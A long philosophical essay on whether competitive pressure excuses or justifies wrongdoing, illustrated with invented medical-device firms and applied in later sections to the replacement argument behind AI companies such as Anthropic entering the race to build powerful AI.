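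So prior fault depends on both what the person could foresee and whether they were justified in entering. Founders often say, as a rescuer would, that they entered to prevent harm. Sabine may have believed that driverless vans would kill fewer people than tired drivers do, and leaders of AI companies have said that less careful people would otherwise lead the field. If such a reason is good, the founder is not at fault merely for entering the race.

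But a rescuer's reason justifies only the risks the rescue requires. The doctor should carry a tent and tell the rescue service where she is going, and if she leaves the tent behind to save time for dinner, she is partly to blame when she has to break into the cabin. Sabine's wish to make the roads safer may justify building the vans, but it does not justify promising the largest fleet in the country when a smaller loan would have paid for a slower start. The reason can also stop applying. If the doctor keeps climbing after she hears that the walker is safe, she is no longer on a rescue. Sabine went into business to make deliveries safer, and once she knows that her vans brake late in the rain, that aim is a reason to take them off the road.

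## Whether a company can plead competition

People often plead competition for a company as well as for themselves. The former chairman of Allied Irish Bank told parliament what competition would have done to the bank, not to him. The plea is odd when made for a company, because a company can go bankrupt but cannot feel fear or go hungry.

Suppose that five companies make glucose monitors and have agreed to test every batch in a cold room. No law requires the test, which adds £4 to the cost of a monitor. Three of the companies stop testing and cut their prices. Without the test, one extra user in every thousand ends up in hospital. Corran, which sells 60,000 monitors a year, and Brack, which sells 15,000, still test. If they continue, Corran will fall from first place in the market to third but still make a profit, while Brack will go bankrupt within a year.

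### Keeping the rules alone

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes considered a similar problem among people who have no government to protect them. In *Of Other Lawes of Nature*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), he sets out rules for living in peace, such as keeping agreements and letting a neutral judge settle disputes. He says these rules always bind in conscience (*in foro interno*), so everyone must want them to hold, but they do not always bind in action (*in foro externo*). Someone who keeps his promises where nobody else does will only "make himselfe a prey to others, and procure his own certain ruine".

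Hobbes did not think this released people from morality altogether. They must still make an "unfeigned and constant endeavour" to keep the rules, and anyone who can rely on others to keep the rules towards him must keep them in return. He also thought it reasonable to keep an agreement once the other side has done its part. This matters to companies, because they owe most of their duties to people other than their rivals. By Hobbes's reasoning, Corran may no longer owe Vell anything under their agreement, because Vell has broken it. But Corran still owes a tested monitor to a woman who has paid for one, because she has kept her side of the bargain.

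### Two "wrongs"

In *When Two 'Wrongs' Make a Right* (1983), the American philosopher Gregory Kavka applies Hobbes's idea to business. He borrows a scene from a novel in which two rivals are in a stalled lift, each pointing a gun at the other. Pointing a loaded gun at someone is normally wrong, but neither man can safely lower his while the other keeps aiming, so each is permitted to keep aiming. Kavka calls a violation of a moral rule offensive if the person wants to gain an advantage over people who keep the rule, and defensive if the person wants to avoid the disadvantage of keeping a rule that others break. He thinks defensive violations are often permissible.

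Kavka's business example is a manufacturer who has put his life's work into a contract with an honest foreign government. Corrupt officials then take over and demand bribes, which his competitors would gladly pay. No law in his own country forbids paying, and he does not think refusing would discourage the corruption. Kavka concludes that the manufacturer may pay. The aircraft maker Lockheed had recently been caught in a real scandal of this kind. Its president, Carl Kotchian, had authorised payments to Japanese officials to help sell airliners, and explained that "we had to follow the functioning system".

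Kavka puts conditions on this permission. The law must be failing to stop the rule-breakers, because otherwise the company could take them to court. The company must also be weak enough for their conduct to threaten it. He doesn't think a company has a significant right to survive for its own sake, so its closure must threaten the vital interests of its owners or employees. Finally, what they stand to lose must outweigh both the harm to innocent people and the unfairness to competitors who still keep the rule.

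This last condition changes the verdict in many cases. If the lift is full of children, it is no longer clear that the two men may keep their guns raised. Kavka also doubts Kotchian's defence, because some high officials lost their posts when the Lockheed payments were exposed. If the company had refused to pay and gone public at once, it might have achieved the same result without bribing anyone.

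On Kavka's account, Corran is not permitted to drop the cold-room test, because being in third place does not threaten its survival. Brack is certainly weak enough to qualify, but if it dropped the test, it would put 15 more people in hospital each year. It would also undercut Corran, which has kept the agreement, and so treat Corran as Vell treated both of them. Kavka observes that people who break a rule defensively also become free-riders, because they benefit from the restraint of those who still comply. As more people stop complying, the rule may collapse, so he thinks leading companies have a special responsibility to keep the rules. If Corran stopped testing, the others would have little reason to start again.

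Kavka mostly writes about what a company is permitted to do, so he is offering a justification. In a note he adds that we might excuse a violation that was still wrong if the harm to others barely outweighs what the company has at stake.

### "Everyone's doing it"

Green (1991), in *When is “Everyone's Doing It” A Moral Justification?*, proposes five conditions under which that claim justifies an act. He accepts that going out of business can count as an unavoidable harm, so long as one has weighed the alternatives reasonably and impartially. But he also asks what would happen if the person's conduct became a public rule. Brack's rule would be that a company may drop a safety test once some of its rivals have dropped it. Any one company could then end testing throughout the industry by being the first to drop it.

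*Green and Everybody's Doing It* (1991) replies that children try this argument on their parents without success. Abraham asked God to spare Sodom if it contained ten just men, but he did not claim that anyone was just for doing what the rest did. This is a good reply to someone who cites only other people's behaviour, but what others do can also change the nature of an act.

Kavka describes an Italian tax system in which companies reported between 30 and 70 per cent less profit than they made. The authorities expected this and treated the reported figure as an opening bid. If officials double whatever a company reports, one that truthfully reports a profit of 100 pays tax on 200. The Italian subsidiary of an American bank was at a disadvantage because its general manager insisted on reporting the true profit. Kavka admires the manager but does not think he was obliged to report it. Understating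 profits deceived nobody when everyone understood the custom. Skipping the cold-room test is different, because the device is no safer for users when other companies skip the test too.

Hughes, in *Breaking the Law Under Competitive Pressure*, agrees about the Italian case because a custom there had replaced the written law. He thinks the answer is different if some competitors evade a tax that the public still expects companies to pay. Every company wants everyone to respect its property, even people who think they have been treated unfairly. If it evades tax because its rivals do, it has no answer to a shoplifter who steals from it because other people are evading tax. Hughes concludes that companies must obey tax, wage and safety laws even if this puts them out of business.

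Hughes makes some exceptions. Workers may evade a tax if paying it would cost them their only means of survival. A removal company may ignore one-hour parking limits if its rivals do so and it would otherwise lose its place in the market, because a business can manage without perfectly efficient parking. If the law required the cold-room test, Hughes would expect Brack to close rather than skip it. His argument is about laws, so it does not settle what Brack should do about an agreement, but the users need protection just as much either way.

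### Everyone acts in self-defence

The Canadian philosopher Joseph Heath raised a difficulty for Kavka in a 2018 article that Silver and Garofalo quote. Heath argues that offence and defence differ only in what a person is thinking, so nobody else can tell them apart. People then regard their own violations as defensive and everyone else's as offensive. Vell might say, and even believe, that it stopped testing because it had heard that Corran was about to stop. Heath thinks the distinction makes matters worse, because it lets all the companies feel entitled to break the agreement.

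Hobbes held that nobody is a fit judge in their own cause, so he would have recognised the problem. The objection is strongest when a company acts on a suspicion about its rivals, and weaker when they have already broken the rule and the company can prove it. Anyone can also count the people in hospital without knowing what the directors were thinking. Heath gives good reason not to take a company's word for its motive, but Kavka's other limits do not depend on motive.

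Heath's earlier paper, *An Adversarial Ethic for Business* (2007), points out that societies deliberately set rivals against each other for the benefit of outsiders. If one runner trains for four hours a day, the others have to do the same to keep up. The most talented runner may still win, but spectators see better races. Steroids put the same pressure on the other runners while damaging their health, so sports authorities ban them. Heath concludes that healthy competition depends on the rules that limit competitors rather than on their intentions.

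By this standard, Corran needs no excuse for undercutting Brack's prices or taking its customers, since that is how competition benefits people with diabetes. Dropping the test also lowers the price, but it makes some of those people ill.

### The state of nature

Silver and Garofalo develop the idea in most detail. They start from Hobbes's "state of nature", in which people have no common authority to protect them from one another. In their view, a person in this position has an excuse for breaking a moral norm if there is no assurance that others will keep the norms that protect her, and if she must break the norm to avoid a setback that would put her vital interests out of reach. Vital interests include survival and what makes a life worth living.

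Silver and Garofalo think that many companies meet the condition about assurance even in countries with effective laws. Governments stop companies from blowing up each other's factories, but allow and even encourage them to drive each other out of business. Silver and Garofalo compare the market to a fight to the death that a government stages for entertainment, in which rules would not make the contestants safe.

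The comparison is misleading because the contestants have a right not to be killed, whereas a company has no right to its customers. Hobbes's honest man falls prey to people who break the rules, but a company can lose its customers to rivals who follow the rules. So a company may be assured that its rivals will behave properly without being assured that it will survive. In this example, Corran and Brack do meet the condition because three rivals have broken the agreement.

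### From disadvantage to ruin

Silver and Garofalo try to answer Heath by replacing the company's motive with something outsiders can study, competitive disadvantage. In management research, this roughly means being in a worse position than one's rivals. They claim that a competitive disadvantage threatens a company's vital interests, and that this threat would excuse conduct necessary to avoid it. They count only a net disadvantage, so a company that is strong in other ways may have to accept a loss. They also refuse the excuse if reasonable managers could have found a less unethical way to avoid the disadvantage.

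This makes the excuse easier to check, though Silver and Garofalo admit that researchers define the term in many ways. It also excuses some companies that Kavka would blame. If moving first brings a large enough advantage, Silver and Garofalo would excuse the first company to adopt an unethical practice, provided it had no better option. Suppose all five companies are still testing, but Vell and Corran each have good reason to think the other is about to stop. Both could have an excuse for stopping, although neither has yet wronged the other.

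The claim that disadvantage threatens a company's vital interests is the weakest step in the argument. Companies can stay in second, third or tenth place for decades. Suppose that falling to third place raises Corran's chance of failing within five years from 2 per cent to 4 per cent. Its risk has doubled, but it will almost certainly survive. Silver and Garofalo's own condition requires a setback that makes the company unlikely to secure its vital interests, and Corran's falls far short of that. If Brack's chance of failing rises from 10 per cent to 90 per cent, Brack does meet the condition. We should therefore ask how likely the company is to fail, which we cannot learn by comparing it with its rivals.

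Silver and Garofalo could reply that small disadvantages add up. They note that one act of pollution may make little difference to a company's survival, while a policy of staying clean in a dirty industry would put it at a disadvantage. This is a fair point about costs that continue from year to year. But if Corran is declining slowly, it can show the decline in its accounts and has time to look for another way to stop it. The argument also does little to excuse a company that refuses to bear a one-time cost. Silver and Garofalo say that competition rarely excuses a company from giving short-term help in an emergency, such as making protective equipment during the Covid pandemic. For the same reason, it would rarely excuse Corran from recalling one faulty batch.

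### Whose survival matters

Silver and Garofalo argue that most people who work for a company cannot use this excuse themselves. If Brack closes, its managers will lose their jobs, but in many countries they will have unemployment benefit, retraining and police protection, so competition between companies does not return them to the state of nature.

Kavka's manufacturer might object that he would lose his life's work. Silver and Garofalo think it is a stretch to call this a vital interest. Yet they also suggest that whatever makes a life meaningful is vital, and for some founders, their company does that. It would be better to admit that a founder can lose something vital and to ask whether that loss is serious enough to excuse what he does to others.

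If the people do not qualify for the excuse, it has to belong to the company. The company must then be an agent, something that can act and have duties of its own. Some scholars deny that it is, and think that calling a company responsible is really a way of talking about its shareholders or employees. Others point to cases in which something has clearly gone wrong although each individual may have acted justifiably. Suppose an engineer at Corran correctly reports that a sensor passed its test at room temperature. Her manager reasonably takes this to mean that it passed every test, and the sales staff rely on him. If a user then gets a false reading on a cold morning, defenders of corporate agency would blame Corran itself.

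Even that is not enough to excuse a company. A person may sometimes break a rule to save her life because her life matters morally, so for a company to have the same excuse, its survival would have to matter for its own sake. Most defenders of corporate responsibility do not claim this, and some argue that companies have no rights because they cannot feel pain. Silver and Garofalo leave the question open.

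They also note that a company usually needs many employees or a complex structure to count as an agent separate from its members. A sole trader or a small partnership therefore cannot use the excuse. Yet small companies are often closest to failure, and Silver and Garofalo themselves cite a finding that half of new American businesses do not survive five years. Large companies are more likely to qualify as agents, but they can usually survive a loss of trade.

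For minor wrongs, it seems too demanding to require a threat to a vital interest. Suppose the five companies had also agreed not to telephone patients at home, and three of them start calling at dinner time. Brack will close unless it does the same. Its managers would all find other work, but managers who cared properly about the patients might still make the calls to keep two hundred colleagues employed. This excuse rests on what the staff would lose, so it does not depend on whether Brack's survival has any value of its own. It does not extend to the cold-room test, because a stay in hospital is far worse for a patient than a phone call at dinner time.

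### The company, its chief executive and a technician

Corran has no excuse for dropping the test. Dropping it to stay in first place would put 60 more people in hospital each year, and Corran has not tried telling customers that it tests its monitors and its cheaper rivals do not.

Brack has a better case, since its rivals have broken the agreement and it really will close. If we accept that its survival matters morally and that it has no other way out, it meets both of Silver and Garofalo's conditions. But those conditions set no limit on the harm a company may do, so they would excuse Brack whether it put 15 people in hospital or 1,500. As with duress, the harm must also be proportionate to the threat, and Brack would probably fail that condition. If Brack closed, its customers could still buy a tested monitor from Corran. The threat to two hundred jobs is still a reason to blame Brack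 less than Corran.

Maud is Brack's chief executive. Even if the company had an excuse, Silver and Garofalo would not extend it to her, because her own vital interests are safe. She might say she owes it to Brack to keep the company alive. Green allows that someone's responsibilities to others in a company can sometimes require them to join in a bad practice, and Silver and Garofalo leave open whether a manager's duty to the company could justify her. But if Brack is only excused, dropping the test is still wrong. Hughes points out that nobody can make a morally valid promise to do something wrong, so Maud's contract cannot oblige her to drop it, though it does oblige her to look hard for savings, a loan or a buyer.

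Maud tells Joss, a technician, to sign certificates saying that the monitors have passed the cold-room test, and threatens to dismiss him if he refuses. Silver and Garofalo accept that a threat of dismissal may amount to duress, which gives Joss a plea that Maud lacks. Fear for his job alone would hardly excuse him, as with the technician who passed a faulty monitor. But if losing the job would also force him to leave the country, and his son would lose hospital treatment as a result, he would have a serious excuse, and Maud would bear much of the blame for his signature. A colleague who only packs the monitors would need less of an excuse than Joss, because the packer does not vouch for their safety.

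### Who may blame them

Silver and Garofalo add that, even if a company has no excuse, the rest of us may lack the standing to blame it, just as a driver who texts at the wheel is in no position to scold another driver for doing so. They argue that blaming companies would be hypocritical if we would probably break the rules ourselves to protect our own vital interests. They also think that the public shares responsibility, because it created and benefits from markets in which this behaviour was foreseeable.

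We can't infer much about what we would do to save a company from what we would do to save our lives, especially if the company's survival has no moral importance of its own. And even if most of us lack standing to blame Vell, Corran can blame it without hypocrisy, because Corran has kept testing and lost first place as a result. So can a user who paid for a tested monitor and ended up in hospital, even though she too benefits from competition between the companies.

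Silver and Garofalo say that if we lack standing to blame a company, our position is equivalent to one in which the company has an excuse. But an excuse means that the company is not to blame, whereas a lack of standing means only that certain people should not blame it. A texting driver who knocks down a cyclist is at fault even if every witness was also texting.

Their point about the public's share of responsibility has a practical use, because the public can change a market it designed. They suggest that if a competitive market is not worth the harm it causes, the public could replace it with a controlled monopoly. A smaller change might be enough for Brack. If the law required the cold-room test and inspectors enforced it, Vell could no longer undercut Brack by skipping it, and Brack would lose its reason to stop testing.

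## The argument that someone worse would do it

Some companies that cite competition make the replacement argument rather than pointing to their own losses. They claim that holding back would change nothing, or make things worse, because another company, possibly a worse one, would act instead. Corran's directors used this argument when they calculated that shipping would put fewer people in hospital than leaving the winter market to Vell.

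The replacement argument is a justification, meaning that if it succeeds, the act was right and there is no wrong to excuse. It does not depend on what the company stood to lose, so a charity with no money at stake could use it too. If the argument fails, the person may still have an excuse on other grounds. Suppose Corran's directors had relied on an official report that greatly overstated the fault in Vell's monitor, and had no reason to doubt it. They were wrong to ship, but like the woman who mistook poison for sugar, they have the excuse of an honest mistake, and competition adds nothing to it. If an hour's checking would have exposed the error, their hurry to beat Vell explains why they did not check but does not excuse them.

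The argument relies on three claims:

1. Someone else will do it if we do not.
2. The outcome will be better if we take part than if we leave it to them.
3. Nothing forbids us to take part, even for the sake of a better outcome.

### George and the keener rival

The English philosopher Bernard Williams invented the best-known test case in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), a book-length debate with J. J. C. Smart. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and cannot find a job. His health is poor, his wife has to work to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a post in a laboratory that does research on chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but the chemist replies that if he refuses, the laboratory will carry on and the job will go to someone with no scruples, who would probably push the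 research along faster.

According to utilitarianism, the view that we should do whatever produces the most happiness overall, George should take the job. Williams disagrees. He objects that utilitarians hold people as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do, which he calls "negative responsibility". This leaves out the idea that each of us is specially responsible for our own acts. George may have built his life around commitments that include opposing these weapons. Williams finds it absurd to ask him to set that opposition aside because another man's ambitions have changed which choice would produce the most happiness. He calls such a demand an attack on George's integrity.

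Williams gives a good reason to let George refuse, but people who use the replacement argument usually want to take part and claim only that doing so is permissible. Another chemist, Ruta, might have spent her career trying to limit the harm these weapons do. If she took the post to slow the work down, she would be acting on her deepest commitment. This would not compromise her integrity, so anyone who objected to her choice would need another reason.

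The rival stays responsible for his own work whatever George decides. Williams makes this point with a second case. Jim, a botanist in South America, comes upon soldiers who are about to shoot twenty villagers. The captain offers to free nineteen of them if Jim shoots the other. If Jim refuses and the captain orders the killings, Jim could have prevented nineteen of the deaths, but he has not made anyone shoot. Williams says that if the captain told Jim "you leave me with no alternative", he would be lying, "like most who use that phrase". Likewise, if George takes the job, he is responsible for the weapons he helps to make, even if the rival would have made worse ones.

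### The hired killer's version

Jonathan Glover, a British philosopher, examined the argument in his 1975 essay "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". His main example is a scientist who works on chemical weapons and says, truthfully, that someone else would do the work if they refused. Glover points out that someone will always be willing to work as a hired killer, or to torture prisoners for the police in apartheid South Africa. If this defence works for the scientist, it seems to work for the killer and the torturer too, yet most people would not take it seriously from them. *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2017) describes an experiment in which participants did not use the defence where a social norm condemned the selfish act.

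Glover thinks the common reply, "What if everyone did the same?", fails. The scientist can say that his policy is to take such jobs only when an equally able person would otherwise take them, and if everyone followed that policy, nothing would change. We could forbid him to consider what other people will do, but following that rule can be disastrous. A country that ignored how its enemies would respond might disarm alone and be destroyed.

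Glover finds it more promising to look at the other consequences of taking the job. The scientist could do useful research instead, while the person who replaces him might not have done any without the job. If he refuses on principle, his colleagues may reconsider such work, whereas a rejected applicant will just complain about the shortage of jobs. He can also campaign against the weapons without looking like a hypocrite. If he takes the job and secretly works slowly, he has to lie every day, and the habit may spread to the rest of his life.

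These effects do not always favour refusal. Glover accepts that a scientist with little influence, a large family, not much money and almost no chance of other work might do better to take the job. He also warns about what he calls spirals, in which each person's choice makes others more likely to choose the same way. When people sell a currency, for example, confidence in it falls and more people sell. Similarly, a company that joins a race may persuade investors that the prize is real, and their money may bring in more companies.

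Glover rejects the claim that one person's share of a harm does not count if it is too small to notice. He imagines a hundred armed bandits who each steal a villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. The next week they feel guilty, so each bandit takes one bean from every bowl instead. No villager could notice the loss of a single bean, but all the bowls end up empty. Glover concludes that each bandit has done a hundredth of the harm. The same reasoning applies to a company that says it speeds up a race too little to matter.

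According to the teaching notes in Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), people who accepted Glover's own view would rationalise terrible behaviour by claiming that their actions make no difference. One of Glover's answers is that a true moral view may sometimes have to stay secret. A company that publishes its reasons cannot use that answer, because its rivals can read and borrow them.

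### Replacement in a market

Economists have studied whether competition strengthens this argument. Dewatripont and Tirole (2023), in *The Morality of Markets*, note that arms firms use it when they sell to dictators, doctors when they overprescribe opioids, and farmers when they keep animals in cages. In these cases buyers reward bad conduct, so a seller with scruples loses business. Dewatripont and Tirole prove that, under certain conditions, more competition does not make such sellers behave worse.

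Suppose Corran could make its monitor check every reading twice. This would prevent some false readings, but buyers dislike waiting and would pay £4 less. Corran can keep its customers by cutting the price by £4. If the directors think the second check is worth more than £4 per monitor to them, they will add it, whether they have one rival or ten. With more rivals, Corran would lose more customers by annoying them, but it would also lose less profit with each one, and these two effects cancel out.

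In the paper, a company picks the level of ethical conduct, *a*, at which α*W*′(*a*) = *c*′(*a*) + φ′(*a*). The left side is the good that slightly better conduct does per item sold, multiplied by how much the company cares about it (α). The right side is the added cost per item plus the price cut needed to keep buyers. The number of rivals does not appear in the equation. The proof assumes that prices can move freely, that the cost of behaving well is proportional to output, and that the company's concern about the harm its trade does is proportional to the amount it sells.

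So the fact that a rival would take the sale does not by itself force a company to lower its standards. But if competition has cut Corran's profit to £3 per monitor, giving up £4 for the second check would mean a loss of £1 on each one. Dewatripont and Tirole show that when buyers reward bad conduct and competition is intense enough, every seller ends up behaving like the least ethical one that is trying to make a profit. A single such company could lower standards across a market that had previously contained only non-profits. They cite a study of hospitals in which non-profits that faced more competition from for-profits gave more weight to financial results when paying and replacing their managers.

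This result threatens the claim that the outcome is better if we take part. A careful company that enters a market to displace a careless one may end up behaving like it. Ponthière and Stevens, in *The Morality of Markets. A Critique* (2025), argue that competitive pressure also helps less ethical suppliers drive out highly ethical ones. But Dewatripont and Tirole remark that entering an immoral industry may be more moral than entering an ethical one if one can make a difference there. Whether a newcomer makes a difference, conforms or is driven out depends largely on how much money it can afford to give up.

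The effect of competition also depends on what buyers can see. Baland and Ferroni (2026), in *Do market forces erode moral actions?*, change one assumption in the model, so that buyers know only how well the industry behaves on average. Suppose buyers would pay £10 more for a monitor if the whole industry improved its testing. If one of five companies improves alone, the average rises by only a fifth as much, so buyers pay £2 more. With ten companies, they pay £1 more. The company that improves bears the whole cost but shares the reward with its rivals, so under this assumption more competition leads to worse conduct, even though buyers want better conduct.

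### The calculated bet

AI companies apply the replacement argument to a much larger danger. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its AI model, Claude, to behave. It says that AI might be one of the most dangerous technologies in history and admits that it may seem odd for Anthropic to build it. The document calls this decision "a calculated bet" and argues that if powerful AI "is coming regardless", it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others.

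Anthropic says that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure, and that competition shapes its own conduct. It does not offer this as an excuse, and adds, "We take full responsibility for our actions regardless." A replacement argument should take this form, but the defence then depends on whether Anthropic is right to bet that it will do better than the developers who would take its place.

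Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic can make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be if the company did not exist. He hopes for a "Race to the Top", in which other companies copy its safety research and responsible practices. When recruits choose Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few recruits have done this, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. This process avoids the difficulty in Baland and Ferroni's model, as long as recruits can tell which company behaves better.

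Amodei says the Race to the Top does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But he admits to "a real tension", because a leading company can pull others upwards more strongly, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who follows the industry closely, replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is drawing its rivals into two races, one towards safer practices and one towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He thinks the first does not make up for the second, because he considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate.

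### Ten per cent or eight

Invented figures can show why the tension Amodei describes matters. Suppose a careless developer leads the field, and the chance that its AI causes a catastrophe is 10 per cent. A more careful company could enter and displace it, cutting the risk to 8 per cent. But its entry would also make everyone hurry, leaving less time for testing.

If the added speed raises the risk by 1 point, the total is 9 per cent, and the careful company has made the world safer by entering. If the added speed raises it by 3 points, the total is 11 per cent, and the company has made things worse, even though it is more careful than the developer it displaced. To justify its entry, the company therefore has to show both that it is the safer of the two and that the extra speed adds less than 2 points. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, each point equals 80 million expected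 deaths.

These figures assume that the careless developer would certainly go ahead. Suppose there is only an 80 per cent chance of that, and otherwise nobody builds the system. The risk if the careful company stays out is then 80 per cent of 10, or 8 per cent. That is lower than the 9 per cent risk if it enters, even when added speed accounts for only 1 point of that risk. On these figures, entry reduces the risk only if the other developer is more than 90 per cent likely to go ahead. "Coming regardless" therefore has to mean close to certain. It also has to mean coming at about the same time, because if the careless developer needed five more years, the world would have five more years to prepare.

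Defenders of the bet can fairly say that it leaves out much of the good they hope to do. If rivals copy the careful company's methods, the risk might fall to 6 per cent instead of 8, and even if the added speed then raised it by 3 percentage points, it would be 9 per cent. This is the strongest argument for the Race to the Top, and it is why the evidence about recruits matters.

Even so, a company may be right to enter but wrong to lead. Amodei says in a footnote that the Race to the Top still works to some extent for a company that is not in front, and Mowshowitz stresses this point. Suppose that from second place the careful company could cut the risk from 10 per cent to 8.5 and would add only 0.3 points through speed. The total would be 8.8 per cent, compared with 9 if it led. A company can make a risky course look good by leaving a better one out of the comparison, as Corran's directors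 did when they compared their launch only with doing nothing.

### Every racer can say it

Suppose three companies each make this calculation separately. Each expects that its entry will cut the risk by 2 points by displacing the careless developer and add 1 point by speeding up development, so that the total falls from 10 per cent to 9. If all three enter, they displace the careless developer only once, but each adds 1 point through speed, so the risk rises to 11 per cent (10 − 2 + 3). Each company's calculation would have been correct if the other two had stayed out.

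Part of the reply is that a careful company would take into account that the others are likely to enter too. Glover made a similar point about voters who stay at home because their party is sure to win. Once they notice that many others are doing the same, they have a reason to vote. The company would have to consider the others before it commits, since a founder who has spent several billion pounds will find it harder to leave.

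Another reply is that an argument can be sound even if people who have no right to it also use it. If three surgeons each claim to be the safest in the city, one of them may be right, but patients would want to see their records. Amodei offers Anthropic's record as evidence, saying the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when doing so hurts it in the near term, and sometimes does not.

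The replacement argument gives a company a reason to take part only while its likely replacement is worse. A company that sincerely relies on the argument should therefore also be willing to make way if a more careful developer appears and is ready to take over its customers and staff. Likewise, if George's friend recommends him for the post because he is the less zealous chemist, the friend should not expect him to keep it when a still less zealous one applies.

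### Who does the sum

The people who estimate these risks usually stand to gain from one answer. Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, thinks that policymakers should take Amodei's views seriously but with some scepticism, because he has "significant skin in the game" as Anthropic's value soars. In the invented calculation, a company that expects 1 point of added speed should enter, and one that expects 3 should not. Nobody can measure the figure that precisely, so a founder could choose the convenient estimate without consciously lying.

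An interested party may still be right, and the people who know most about how AI companies respond to one another tend to work for them. A company can make its estimate more credible by letting outsiders check it and by saying in advance what would make it withdraw. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That condition is not enough for the argument, because a company could go on believing that safe AI is possible while adding more risk by speeding up development than it removes by being careful. It should also promise to slow down or stop in that case.

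### Nobody asked the public

So far this section has only compared outcomes, but the argument also claims that nothing forbids us to take part. Glover's example of a hired killer challenges that claim. Suppose a gang is certain to have a witness killed, and Dolores would kill him painlessly while her rival would be cruel. The witness is better off if Dolores takes the job, but hardly anyone thinks she may murder him. AI companies are not trying to kill anyone, so the ban on murder does not apply to them directly. But they do expose people to a risk, and people can object to that even when nobody means them harm.

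In Jim's case, the villagers beg him to accept the captain's offer. Williams thinks that accepting is probably right, though he does not base that judgment on their pleas. The billions of people whom a catastrophe would affect made no such request of the AI companies. If an electrician breaks into a house at night and replaces dangerous wiring, she makes the family safer, but they can still complain that she should have asked first.

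A defender could answer that the family was at home and the electrician had time to ask them, whereas a company cannot ask everyone on Earth. People would presumably prefer a 9 per cent risk from one developer to a 10 per cent risk from another. This reply works better for AI than for glucose monitors, because a catastrophe that killed everyone would kill the same people whichever company caused it.

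But people who prefer 9 per cent to 10 may accept neither, and may want somebody to stop both developers. Their preference does not give the better company permission to continue. If a mugger demands £100 and a politer one offers to take £90 instead, the victim may choose the second without making the money a gift.

The company cannot consult everyone, but governments can set limits on the public's behalf, however imperfectly. A company that says it entered the race only to reduce the risk to the public should want such limits, and should accept them even if they require it to stop.

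## Duties that remain when others do not comply

A company may sincerely want limits on a race and still have to make decisions before anyone has set them. This is a case of nonideal agency, which means acting when one cannot rely on others to do what they ought. The usual starting point for the subject is John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971), which works out principles for a society in which everyone complies. Rawls assigned the problems that arise when some people do not comply, such as punishment and just war, to what he called partial compliance theory. He held that even when others act unjustly, each of us must comply with the just institutions we have and, if the burden on us is not too great, help set up those we lack.

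The duty to help set up just institutions applies to Brack, the small company whose rivals have dropped the cold-room test. Whether or not it keeps testing in the meantime, it should push for a rule requiring every company to run the test.

### The murderer at the door

Immanuel Kant held that you may not lie even to a murderer who asks whether your friend is hiding in your house. Christine Korsgaard argued in *The Right to Lie* (1986) that Kant's theory is less rigid than he was. One version of his basic principle requires us to act only on a policy that we could will everyone to adopt. Korsgaard thinks lying to murderers passes this test, because the murderer assumes you don't know what he is planning, so the lie would work even if everybody told it. Another version, which forbids treating people merely as means, rules out the lie.

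Korsgaard proposed that the first version of Kant's categorical imperative sets a minimum we must meet whatever others do, while the second describes an ideal for people who can trust one another. We may depart from the ideal when we deal with evil, but we should still work towards conditions in which we could live by it.

Suppose five monitor makers used to warn one another about faulty components, but one of them, Vell, has begun using the warnings to poach customers. Corran, another of the five, may stop sending warnings to Vell, because such openness depends on trust. But selling untested monitors as tested would still fall below the minimum standard. If every company did it, buyers would stop believing the label and the deception would no longer work.

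Tamar Schapiro argues in *Kantian Rigorism and Mitigating Circumstances* (2006) that other people's wrongdoing can change what an act means. Telling the truth usually treats the listener as a partner in deciding what to do, but telling it to a murderer who asks where his victim is makes you his helper. This explains why custom could permit Italian companies to understate their profits, while rivals' conduct did not permit Brack to skip the cold-room test. A company that relies on this idea has to show that its rivals changed what its act means to the person it affects.

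### Doing one's share

Liam Murphy argued in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000) that people do not owe a larger share of a common burden when others refuse theirs. Suppose a hundred villagers need to raise £100,000 for blankets after a flood, and fifty of them pay nothing. On Murphy's view, the other fifty still owe £1,000 each, not £2,000, because it would be unfair to make them cover the defaulters' share as well. The refusals do not lower anyone's share either, since £1,000 still buys blankets.

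Murphy's limit is hard to accept in an emergency. If two people pass a pond where two children are drowning, and one of them walks away, the other cannot justify saving only one child by saying she has done her share. But Murphy was writing about the duty to help people. Companies have a stricter duty not to harm them, and Brack's buyers are not asking it to make up for Vell's failures.

Other people's refusal can reduce what we owe when our contribution would be wasted without theirs. If the villagers wanted a flood wall, and half a wall would keep out no water, they could keep their money until enough others had committed. The cold-room test is like the blankets, because each test protects a user whatever Vell does. A pause in AI development is more like the wall. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, quotes Anthropic's view that stopping alone "would change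 who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. The comparison is imperfect, since one company's convincing commitment to go slowly may lead others to slow down too. Even where restraint alone would be wasted, a villager can still offer to pay if the others do.

### A professor in Favoria

Ceva and Bagnoli (2021), in *Individual Responsibility under Systemic Corruption*, argue that particular people can still be to blame when wrongdoing is everywhere. In their imagined state of Favoria, Professor Desert sits on a research grants committee whose members trade favours. The chair wants to fund a stale proposal from a man who recently helped one of the chair's protégés. Desert prefers an innovative proposal by a younger researcher, but colleagues telephone to hint that she will lose her seat if she opposes him. Desert, who has given up having a family for her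 career, votes with the chair.

Ceva and Bagnoli compare Desert with Mary, whom gunmen force to let them into a newspaper office by threatening to kill her infant daughter. Both women deliberate and choose, so both are responsible for what they do. They would not blame Mary, because every option open to her was wrong, but they would blame Desert unless weightier considerations supported her choice. Favoria gave Desert a vote so that she would pick the best research, and protecting her own status is not a reason the job allows her to act on.

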